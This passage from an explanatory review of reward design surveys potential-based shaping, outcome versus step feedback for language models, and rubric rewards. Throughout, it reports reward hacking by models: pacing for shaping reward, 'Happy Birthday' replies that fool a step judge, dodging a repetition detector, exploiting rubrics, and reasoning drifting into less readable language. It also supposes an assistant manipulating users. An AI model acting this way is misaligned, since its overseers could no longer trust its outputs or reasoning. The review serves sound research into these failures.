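The same mistake occurs when language models write the reward function. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a model write shaping rewards for small grid games. In a game about unlocking a door, one of its functions gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.

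### How experts tune dense rewards

These flaws are easy to spot by adding up the rewards over a whole episode, but the grid-world study by Booth and colleagues suggests that designers seldom do this. Its 30 experts each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for the agent that needs food and water. Each expert had to train at least three agents, and the ten best results earned a bonus.

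A reward function in this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The simplest correct choice is 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the experts added shaping. They tried about four reward functions each, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over an episode.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward function and compared it with the best policy for the simple one. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

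For example, one expert's function gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. When the food is three steps from the water, the agent will probably reach it before becoming thirsty, so the trip is worthwhile. When the food is nine steps away, the chance of this is about 39%, and the agent gets more reward by staying at the water for 0.5 a step. The study used a new layout for each agent, so an expert who trained only a few agents could easily miss the problem.

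Many experts also *overfitted* their reward functions, tuning them to one algorithm or group of settings so that they worked poorly with others. To measure this, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every function an expert had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. Of 22 experts who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. With one discarded function, the agent stayed fed for an average of about 28 steps per episode during training, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one. The experts may still have chosen well for their own set-ups, because the retraining did not use their settings.

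Booth and colleagues got a similar result in a larger test without human designers, in which they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12). One function kept agents fed for about 6 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8. In a comparison of 107 functions from the expert study, the simple reward for being fed performed best for two of the four algorithms.

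These results come from a single small game, though experts seem unlikely to make fewer mistakes in a more complicated one. A follow-up, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), offers a way to catch some of these mistakes before training. A person ranks several example episodes, and a score from −1 to 1 measures how closely the reward function's totals agree with that ranking. In the same game, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions, with and without access to the score. With it, they picked functions that led to good policies 41% more often. The score can only catch an exploit, such as an agent standing at the water, if one of the ranked episodes shows it.

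Wang and colleagues' results show both the benefit and the harm of shaping. The table gives average success rates over ten runs for four of their games. For the third column, a language model wrote the reward function once. For the fourth, the model was warned about common mistakes and could revise the function up to three times after short trial runs.

| Game | Success reward only | Model-written | Model-revised | Hand-written |
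|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (several steps along a corridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap (get past lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find the way through four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped most in the games with keys, where an agent rarely succeeds by chance and the intermediate steps are obvious. In LavaGap and FourRooms, the success reward alone did best, although its lead over the hand-written reward in LavaGap was well within the variation between runs.

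Wang and colleagues also used an automatic warning for exploits, which flagged any reward function that gave high reward with low success. It sometimes flagged functions that were working. In one set of three runs on KeyCorridor, turning it off raised the success rate from 71% to 100%.

### Shaping that cancels out

The bicycle agent would have gained nothing by circling if driving away had cost as much as driving closer earned. In the paper that Klassen's lecture presents, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds

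$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with this added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. This is *potential-based shaping*.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by adding up the shaping rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. For three steps, the discounted sum is

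$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big)$$

The potential of each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For an episode of any length, this leaves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i F(s_i, s_{i+1}) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can influence $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ by choosing where and when the episode ends, so the designer has to set the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode. The shaping rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. Adding the same constant to every return from a given start can't change which policy is best.

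Grześ gives an example of what goes wrong without this rule. An agent can end the episode in one of two states, the first with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first gives a total reward of $1000\gamma$ and entering the second gives $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. The rule also applies when an episode runs out of time. The state where it stopped can keep its usual potential in other episodes that continue past it.

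In the coin example, the potential can be −0.1 times the distance to the coin, so it rises from −2 at the start to 0 at the coin. Without discounting, each step toward the coin adds 0.1 to the total reward and each step away subtracts 0.1. The table compares total rewards for three ways of spending the episode.

| Behaviour | Coin only | 0.1 per step closer, no charge for stepping back | Potential-based |
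|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the coin | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pace for 1,000 steps | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Pace for 980 steps, then walk to the coin | 1 | 52 | 3 |

Every episode now earns exactly 2 on top of the task reward, so pacing no longer has an advantage over walking to the coin. Pacing still earns the 2 because the potential goes to zero when time runs out, which makes up for the agent being far from the coin.

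The discount factor in the formula also matters. If a designer uses the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as the shaping reward while the algorithm discounts later rewards, the intermediate potentials no longer cancel completely. The agent then receives a small extra reward, $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)$ before discounting, for each step it spends in an intermediate state $s$. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robo-Dopamine* that such rewards can lead a robot to favour lingering in states that look like good progress over finishing the task.

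*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. A designer can therefore let a model estimate progress without changing which policy is best.

### What safe shaping changes

If potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, it can only help by changing how the agent learns that policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for algorithms that keep a table of *Q-values*, shaping has the same effect as changing the table's initial values. Q-values are estimates of the return after taking a given action in a given state.

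Wiewiora compared two such learners. One starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its estimates for each state start at that state's potential. Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount. Their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, so both learners rank the actions the same way and, with the usual rules for choosing actions, behave identically.

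In this setting, potential-based shaping is just a different set of starting estimates. Good estimates save a lot of exploration, but Wiewiora points out that if they start too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

Robotics researchers have mostly used shaping without this guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running, notes that most successful robot learning relied on simpler, direct rewards. Such rewards can hinder learning later in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), a robot learned to plug in a USB connector. It progressed faster at first with a hand-designed shaped reward, but its final performance was substantially better with a sparse reward. The researchers suggest that the shaped reward may have created competing goals. Shaping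 doesn't always lower final performance, since the crystal-turning agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* ended up equally good with either reward.

Some newer robot systems use the safe form of shaping. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to predict how much of a task a robot has completed and uses the prediction as the potential, both in simulation and on real robots. Tan and colleagues do something similar with a model trained on over 3,400 hours of video. After one demonstration of a new task, their robot went from almost no success to a 95% success rate in about 150 attempts, which took roughly an hour. That result comes from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the shaping contributed.

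Tan and colleagues' system also treats a progress estimate as less reliable when two ways of computing it disagree, because a robot in an unfamiliar situation might otherwise learn to seek falsely high estimates. This precaution is still useful because, although the theorem guarantees that a wrong potential can't change the best policy, it can mislead the robot for much of its training.

### Safe or informative

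Because of this guarantee, making rewards denser through potential-based shaping does not help determine the intended goal. The shaping changes every policy's average return by the same amount, so a proxy goal that fitted the training levels to within $\varepsilon$ still fits them equally well. This is the harmless ambiguity between reward functions that Skalse and colleagues describe.

To rule out a goal that the task reward allows, the designer must add a reward that changes how policies rank, as the penalty for breaking the vase does. But such a reward can also favor the wrong policies, as the reward for driving toward the goal did for the bicycle agent. Shaping therefore seems unable to add information about the goal while remaining guaranteed safe, and any information it does add is only as good as the designer's guess.

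This dilemma is incomplete, because a reward can change how policies compare without changing what the task requires. The vase penalty is smaller than the reward for the coin, so fetching the coin is still always worthwhile, and going around the vase is best. The shaping breaks a tie between policies that were equally good under the old reward, so the best policies under the new reward are a subset of the old best ones.

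For this to work, the added rewards must stay small over the whole episode, not just at each step. The reward of 0.1 for a step closer is small beside a coin worth 1, but an agent that collects it 500 times earns 50. Giving a bonus only once prevents this buildup, but Wang and colleagues point out that even a one-time bonus can change which episodes earn the most reward.

*Tev* (2026) takes a similar middle course for agents built on language models. The training method compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds on 5% of attempts, about 44% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. A success-only reward then gives every attempt in the group the same total, so the method can't tell which were better. Potential-based shaping wouldn't help, since it would add the same constant to all 16 totals. *Tev* instead leaves out the correction at the end,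 so a failed attempt earns up to $\lambda$ depending on its progress, which is always less than the $1 + \lambda$ that a successful attempt earns.

Under that ordering, an agent that can reliably succeed still earns the most by doing so, but when success is partly luck, a policy that succeeds less often can earn more. Take $\lambda = 0.5$ and two invented policies. One succeeds in half its attempts and makes no progress in the others, for an average reward of 0.75. The other succeeds in only 40% but gets 90% of the way in the rest, for an average of 0.87. The progress measure also has to match the task. *Tev* relies on exact progress toward a known correct result, and cites a finding that similar agents collapse in groups without a success when the shaping does not match the task.

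Even when settling ties works, it can separate goals only if they lead to different behaviour in training, so it would not have helped the coin agent.

### Whether the path of learning matters

The theorem compares policies by their returns. It does not predict which of several equally good policies an agent will learn, or how far training will get before it stops. Safe shaping might therefore influence which goal the agent learns without ruling any goal out.

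Wiewiora showed that, for a learner that stores its value estimates in a table, safe shaping is equivalent to starting with different estimates. Starting points may also affect the goals that neural networks learn, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents differed only in their random seeds but preferred different colours.

Shaping can also change what a critic learns. Klassen's lecture shows that with potential-based shaping, the correct estimate for a state is its old value minus its potential. If the potential equaled the old value, the correct estimate would be zero everywhere, so the critic would not learn to assign a high value to the end wall. This would hardly help the policy, because once the critic's estimates have converged, the extra terms cancel in the signal that trains the policy, and each move gets the same score as it did without shaping. Shaping can affect the policy only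 before then, while the critic's estimates are still wrong.

Shaping might also help by speeding up learning. Elliott and colleagues' mouse went for the corner before it learned to go for the cheese, so with faster learning it might start going for the cheese before training ended. Some training levels would still need to have the cheese away from the corner.

Experiments confirm that the path affects performance. *From Sparse to Dense* reports gains from switching to denser rewards through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged. Booth and colleagues found that performance also differed widely between algorithms using the same reward function. With one function that was correct in the easy layouts, agents stayed fed for about 28 steps per episode under one algorithm and about 3 under another. But neither result shows that the agents' goals changed.

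Even if the path does influence the goal, a designer has no obvious way to make the coin the goal. In the standard CoinRun levels, shaping rewards for approaching the coin would lead the agent along the same path as shaping rewards for approaching the spot beside the wall.

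## Grading the answer or grading the steps in language models

Developers of language models also choose between *outcome feedback*, which scores only the final result, and *process feedback*, which scores the steps that led to it. For many of these models, the steps are the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, called the *reasoning trace*.

A widely used form of outcome feedback is *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model this way on maths, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. For maths, a rule compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, a compiler ran the model's program on a set of tests. There was also a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, but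 none for what the reasoning said. The algorithm then compared the attempts with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and training makes an attempt more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and the format rewards are equal, each correct attempt has an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. On a 2024 mathematics competition, this training raised the share of problems the model solved on its first try from 15.6% to 77.9%.

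### What the answer check cannot separate

A model can earn full reward from such a check while pursuing any of at least three goals: reasoning correctly, reaching the right answer by any route, or passing the check.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example of a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model that had learned from final answers correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and answered 12. Because that answer is right, it earns the same reward as a sound solution.

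The problem also occurs outside maths. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) describes models that draw a box around a requested object in a picture. Two attempts with the same box get the same accuracy reward, even if the model names the requested object in one trace and something unrelated in the other.

The goal of passing the check differs from the goal of being right only where the check is wrong. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, for example, the hard-coded programs passed the visible test without solving the general problem.

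### The first direct comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often human raters found a faulty step in solutions with the right answer.

The most outcome-based method started with a model shown five worked examples and repeatedly trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The most process-based method trained the model to imitate human-written solutions. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote on the answer or with a *reward model*, a second language model that scores solutions. The outcome-trained reward model predicted whether a solution would end in the right answer, and the step-trained one predicted whether the steps so far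 were correct.

| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
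| Imitation, then rewards from the outcome-trained model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the step-trained model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows support the worry about outcome feedback. The two methods got nearly the same share of answers wrong, but the one that learned from final answers made more reasoning errors on the way to right answers. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters report it, the rate of faulty steps is 7.9% for the method that learned from final answers and 4.8% for the other. If one rater is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

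However, these two rows don't compare sparse rewards with dense ones, because the process-based model learned by imitation, without rewards. The last two rows come closer to that comparison, and the step-trained reward model had no advantage there. Both models had already learned from human solutions by then. The step-trained reward model had also started as a copy of the outcome-trained one and learned from only 1,560 annotated solutions.

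The outcome-trained reward model did well because it had learned to recognize correct steps, a proxy for its training target that happened to be what the researchers wanted. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They caution that the result may not hold in other subjects, since faulty steps in maths seldom lead to the right answer.

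About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more feedback. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The step-trained reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting.

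This is good evidence that step labels help a reward model recognize solutions with right answers. But Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so they did not measure how often the reasoning was sound. They also did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the study doesn't show what a model would learn from step rewards.

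A smaller experiment in the same paper helps explain where the benefit comes from. Lightman and colleagues labelled one set of solutions in three ways. The first method labelled each solution by its final answer. The second also gave each solution a single label, but the label came from the large step-trained model, which could reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The third used that model's label for each step, up to the first mistake.

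Reward models trained on the second kind of label did noticeably better than those trained on the first, and the third kind did best of all. Only the change from the first kind to the second helps separate sound solutions from those that reached the right answer by luck, and it does so without making feedback more frequent. The change from the second to the third mostly adds the location of the mistake.

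### Whether checking answers improves reasoning

Models trained only on final answers may still learn to reason better, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about the group comparison that DeepSeek used. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a right answer after sound reasoning, $\beta$ the probability after unsound reasoning, and $p$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group of attempts, the average scores are

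$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-p(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training on average makes sound reasoning more likely.

Suppose half the attempts are sound, and that sound attempts reach the right answer with probability $\alpha = 0.9$ and unsound ones with probability $\beta = 0.3$. The average reward is then 0.6 and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.49. After subtracting the average and dividing by $\sigma$, sound attempts score about +0.61 on average and unsound ones about −0.61. But the theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one group. A rare shortcut that always produced the right answer would score $(1 - 0.6)/0.49$, or about +0.82, and training would reinforce it more strongly than sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues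 acknowledge that training may reinforce faulty habits that happen to give right answers.

The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depends on the training problems. If a model can guess the answer from a question's wording, the gap may be close to zero, so checking the answer hardly favours sound reasoning. Questions on which guesses and shortcuts fail make the check favour sound reasoning, just as levels with the coin away from the end make the reward favour going to the coin over going to the end.

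To test the theory, Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training on final answers. Earlier studies had found that, given enough tries, a model without this training often solves as many problems as the trained one. Wen and colleagues counted a try as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on two sets of competition problems, even with 1,024 tries. The difference was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on a set with many physics problems.

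They also tracked the model's reasoning during their own training run. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose throughout. But after 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. Grading only the answers can do little to correct those flaws, because a group of attempts that all reach the right answer gives no training signal.

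A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning in these experiments. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each trace and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but it still made mistakes. The evidence therefore supports an overall improvement more strongly than any exact rate of sound reasoning.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar benefit for models that check solutions. A model rewarded only for correctly predicting whether a solution's outcome was right also got better at judging individual steps. The paper's explanation holds only if the correctness of the steps determines the outcome and the model needs its written reasoning to predict that outcome. If the model could guess the outcome another way, training would give it less incentive to check the steps.

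### Right answers without valid proofs

A proof is judged by its reasoning and may have no final number to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

The researchers therefore trained a *verifier*, a model that reads a whole proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They rewarded it for matching human experts' scores. This reward had the same weakness as an answer check, because the verifier could earn full reward for giving a bad proof the right score even if it invented the faults it listed.

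They added a second checker to judge whether the faults listed by the verifier were real and justified its score. With this checker in the reward, the average quality of the fault reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the same checker. The accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so it could not have distinguished the two versions of the verifier.

The proof-writing model got most of its reward from the verifier's score and the rest from assessing its own proof honestly. With a lot of computation at test time, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates; the best human score was 90. Human experts confirmed these results.

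The main reward in this system is sparse because the verifier gives one score for a whole proof. But that score depends on every step, much as a check for a broken vase at the end of an episode depends on the route the agent took.

### Drift in the language of the reasoning

An answer check also doesn't require a model to write its reasoning in language that people can follow. DeepSeek's first version, which learned only from the rewards for answers and format, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. For the next version, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance.

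Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that rewards for final answers put no limit on such changes. They measure a model's *language drift* as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $P$ gives the probability that people would write a certain trace and answer to question $x$, and $\pi$ gives the model's probability. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is large when the model almost never writes something that people fairly often would.

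The reward depends only on the answer, so a model's traces can drift without limit while its average reward never falls, as long as its answers stay equally good. Imitation training limits drift, because a model that drifts too far from its example texts predicts them worse. The theorem shows that answer rewards permit unlimited drift, but Sullivan and Koller stress that these rewards do not by themselves cause it.

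They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that reasoning may therefore have to become less readable as models improve. The proof supports this less than it seems to, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the traces. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and people who write a given trace go on to the right one 60% of the time. A model that writes exactly the same traces but answers correctly 99.9% of the time has a drift of about 2.1. If it answers correctly 99.9999% of the time, its drift rises to about 4.9, even though its reasoning is unchanged.

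Sullivan and Koller reply that this should still count as drift. They argue that if a model wrote people's faulty reasoning on a problem they usually get wrong, then gave the right answer, it would be using the words in a different sense. That is plausible for such a model, but a model could instead write the sound reasoning traces that people produce only occasionally, and the theorem does not show that this would lower its reward.

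Their experiments are more direct evidence about readability. They trained three small models on GSM8K, either with answer rewards or by imitation, and ran each combination five times. Other language models then read part of a trace, without the question, and guessed which answer it was leading to. For two of the models, traces were harder to follow after training with answer rewards, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. Separate answer-reward runs of the same model also had more trouble reading each other's traces than imitation runs did, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction.

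The third model showed almost no such difference. It could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its first answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. The comparison covers only three models, so other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

### Why DeepSeek set step scores aside

DeepSeek tried scoring each step, which seems the obvious remedy for how much answer checks leave open, but decided against it for three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Finally, DeepSeek found that using a learned model for scoring steps inevitably led to reward exploits, and retraining that model would have taken more computation and complicated the training.

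The developers add that their failed attempts don't prove the method can't work, and they found step-scoring models useful for choosing among finished solutions. Their third reason also applies to models that score only outcomes, and they avoided all learned reward models for reasoning tasks. When they later used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, they limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer training could lead the model to exploit those rewards.

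Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) give an example of these exploits in *Stop Summation*. They trained a step-scoring model on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, then used its scores as rewards for models learning competition maths. At first they valued each step by adding up the scores still to come, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Training collapsed by the 25th update. By the 80th, the model's average result on five sets of problems had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

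In one example, a solution began with three steps of planning, followed by six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. The judge rated the planning highly and the mistakes poorly, so the update made planning more likely and the calculations less likely. Models trained this way ended up planning without ever solving the problem.

Adding up step scores also rewards padding. Suppose a solution has nine harmless steps that score 0.9 each and a tenth, containing a fatal mistake, that scores −0.8. Its total is 7.3, while a correct solution with three steps worth 0.9 each totals 2.7. The same flaw lets an agent earn more reward by pacing back and forth than by fetching a coin.

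Cheng and colleagues instead valued a solution by its worst step. In the invented example, the padded solution is then worth −0.8 and the short one 0.9. This worked much better, and the model matched the accuracy of one trained on answer checks after about 30% as many updates. But exploits still appeared around update 270, when the step scores rose sharply while the share of right answers fell.

By then, the model had started writing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The judge processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow, so it didn't mark these replies as wrong. In another variant, the researchers averaged the reward in a way that penalized solutions with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

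Checking the final answers to just a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The table shows the average results on the five problem sets for three starting models.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer checks | Worst-step scores | Worst-step scores plus 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
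| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination did best each time, but its five-point lead over answer checks for the second model comes almost entirely from one problem set. These figures all measure right answers, so they don't show whether step scores made the reasoning sounder.

Answer checks failed in one of these experiments too. In a run that combined answer checks with doubled step scores, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that still passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers withheld the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

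### Checklists and rubrics

Open questions, such as requests for medical advice, may have no single right answer and no clear steps. For these, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The response still gets only one reward, but that reward combines many separate judgements.

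Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which a response had just started to earn credit and asked three stronger models whether the response met them. With the weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Typical grading mistakes were crediting a response that met only half of a criterion or merely touched on the right topic.

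Using a stronger grader did not fix the flaws in the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare the medical model trained with the strong grader against the same model before training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

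A likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing useful facts is easier than listing every way of being wrong. The researchers did not retrain the model with a rebalanced rubric, so the evidence for this explanation is a correlation. They also ran each set-up only once.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that as the total rubric score rose, the scores for some aspects of quality systematically fell, because the model could make up for them with higher scores on others. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that models exploit fixed rubrics. It proposes randomly leaving out some criteria each time, so that a simple template is less likely to satisfy the grader. This makes the reward harder to exploit, but it doesn't add criteria that were missing from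 the rubric.

### When a step score adds information

A designer might want sound reasoning or only right answers, and a step score distinguishes these goals only on attempts where the answer is right but the reasoning is faulty, or the reverse. If every right answer in training came from sound steps, a perfect step score would help the model find its mistakes sooner, but it would not favour sound reasoning over merely getting the right answer. Uesato and colleagues found faulty steps behind some right answers, so such attempts occur at least for some models and problems.

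The judge must then recognize these cases, including new ones that the model discovers during training. Replies such as "Happy Birthday" fooled a judge trained on 800,000 human labels, presumably because people had labelled only attempted solutions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a formal rule about the inputs and outputs of that kind of step. Such a check is much harder to fool, but it covers only what the rule describes, so a step with the right form can pass even when it is the wrong step to take.

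How the scores are combined also matters. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* points out that if the trace and answer scores are added, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. With a maximum of 1 for each, a perfect trace with a wrong answer earns as much as a bad trace with a right one. Shao and colleagues multiplied the scores when they trained their verifier, so an accurate verdict backed by invented faults earned nothing.

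Even a flawless judge of written steps sees only the text, and Uesato and colleagues note that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network without being written down. Step scores would then reward a model for writing sound steps even if it didn't use them to reach its answer, and even if it had learned to aim at the judge's approval.

Step scores could help most when bad steps lead to good results. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns from users' reported satisfaction and could raise it by manipulating them. In Wen and colleagues' theorem, $\beta$ would then be greater than $\alpha$, and outcome rewards would make the bad behaviour more likely. Scoring each action on its own merits could remove that incentive. But no program can check whether advice is manipulative, so the score would have to come from a person or a learned judge, and a model in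 training can learn to exploit either.

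## Varying the training situations

Each extra score for a step adds a judgement that the designer can get wrong. The designer can instead keep a simple, correct reward for success and vary the situations in which the agent earns it, so that different goals no longer produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tried this in CoinRun. They trained a series of agents with the usual reward of 10 for touching the coin, but put the coin at a random reachable spot in some share of the training levels. Agents trained with the coin moved in just 2% of levels ran past it far less often in the test, and moving it more often reduced this further.

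That is a large improvement given how little reward is at stake. In 10,000 training levels, 2% is 200 distinguishing levels, where an agent can lose reward by pursuing the proxy goal. An agent that finishes every level but never gets a moved coin earns 98,000 of the 100,000 available, or 98%. It would probably lose less than that, because it would pick up some moved coins on the way. If it got them at the 59.13% rate of Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent, it would miss about 82 of the 200 and earn 99.2%.

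Moved coins can provide a strong training signal even if they have little effect on the average reward. An agent that runs past a moved coin loses the whole reward for that level, and if 2% of levels have one, a training run of at least 200,000 episodes would include at least 4,000 such levels. An agent that reaches some of these coins by accident also gets its reward early, which reinforces the moves that led there.

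### How far the coin or the cheese has to move

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved. In each training level, they placed it at random within a range that ended at the right-hand edge, with possible positions spaced 10% of the level's length apart. Agents trained with the coin in the last 20% of the level went for it in the test wherever it was. That range allows positions 80%, 90% and 100% of the way along, so the coin was away from the end in most training levels, but never by more than 20% of the level's length.

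Small displacements worked less well in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and trained agents with regions of size 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because by then the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

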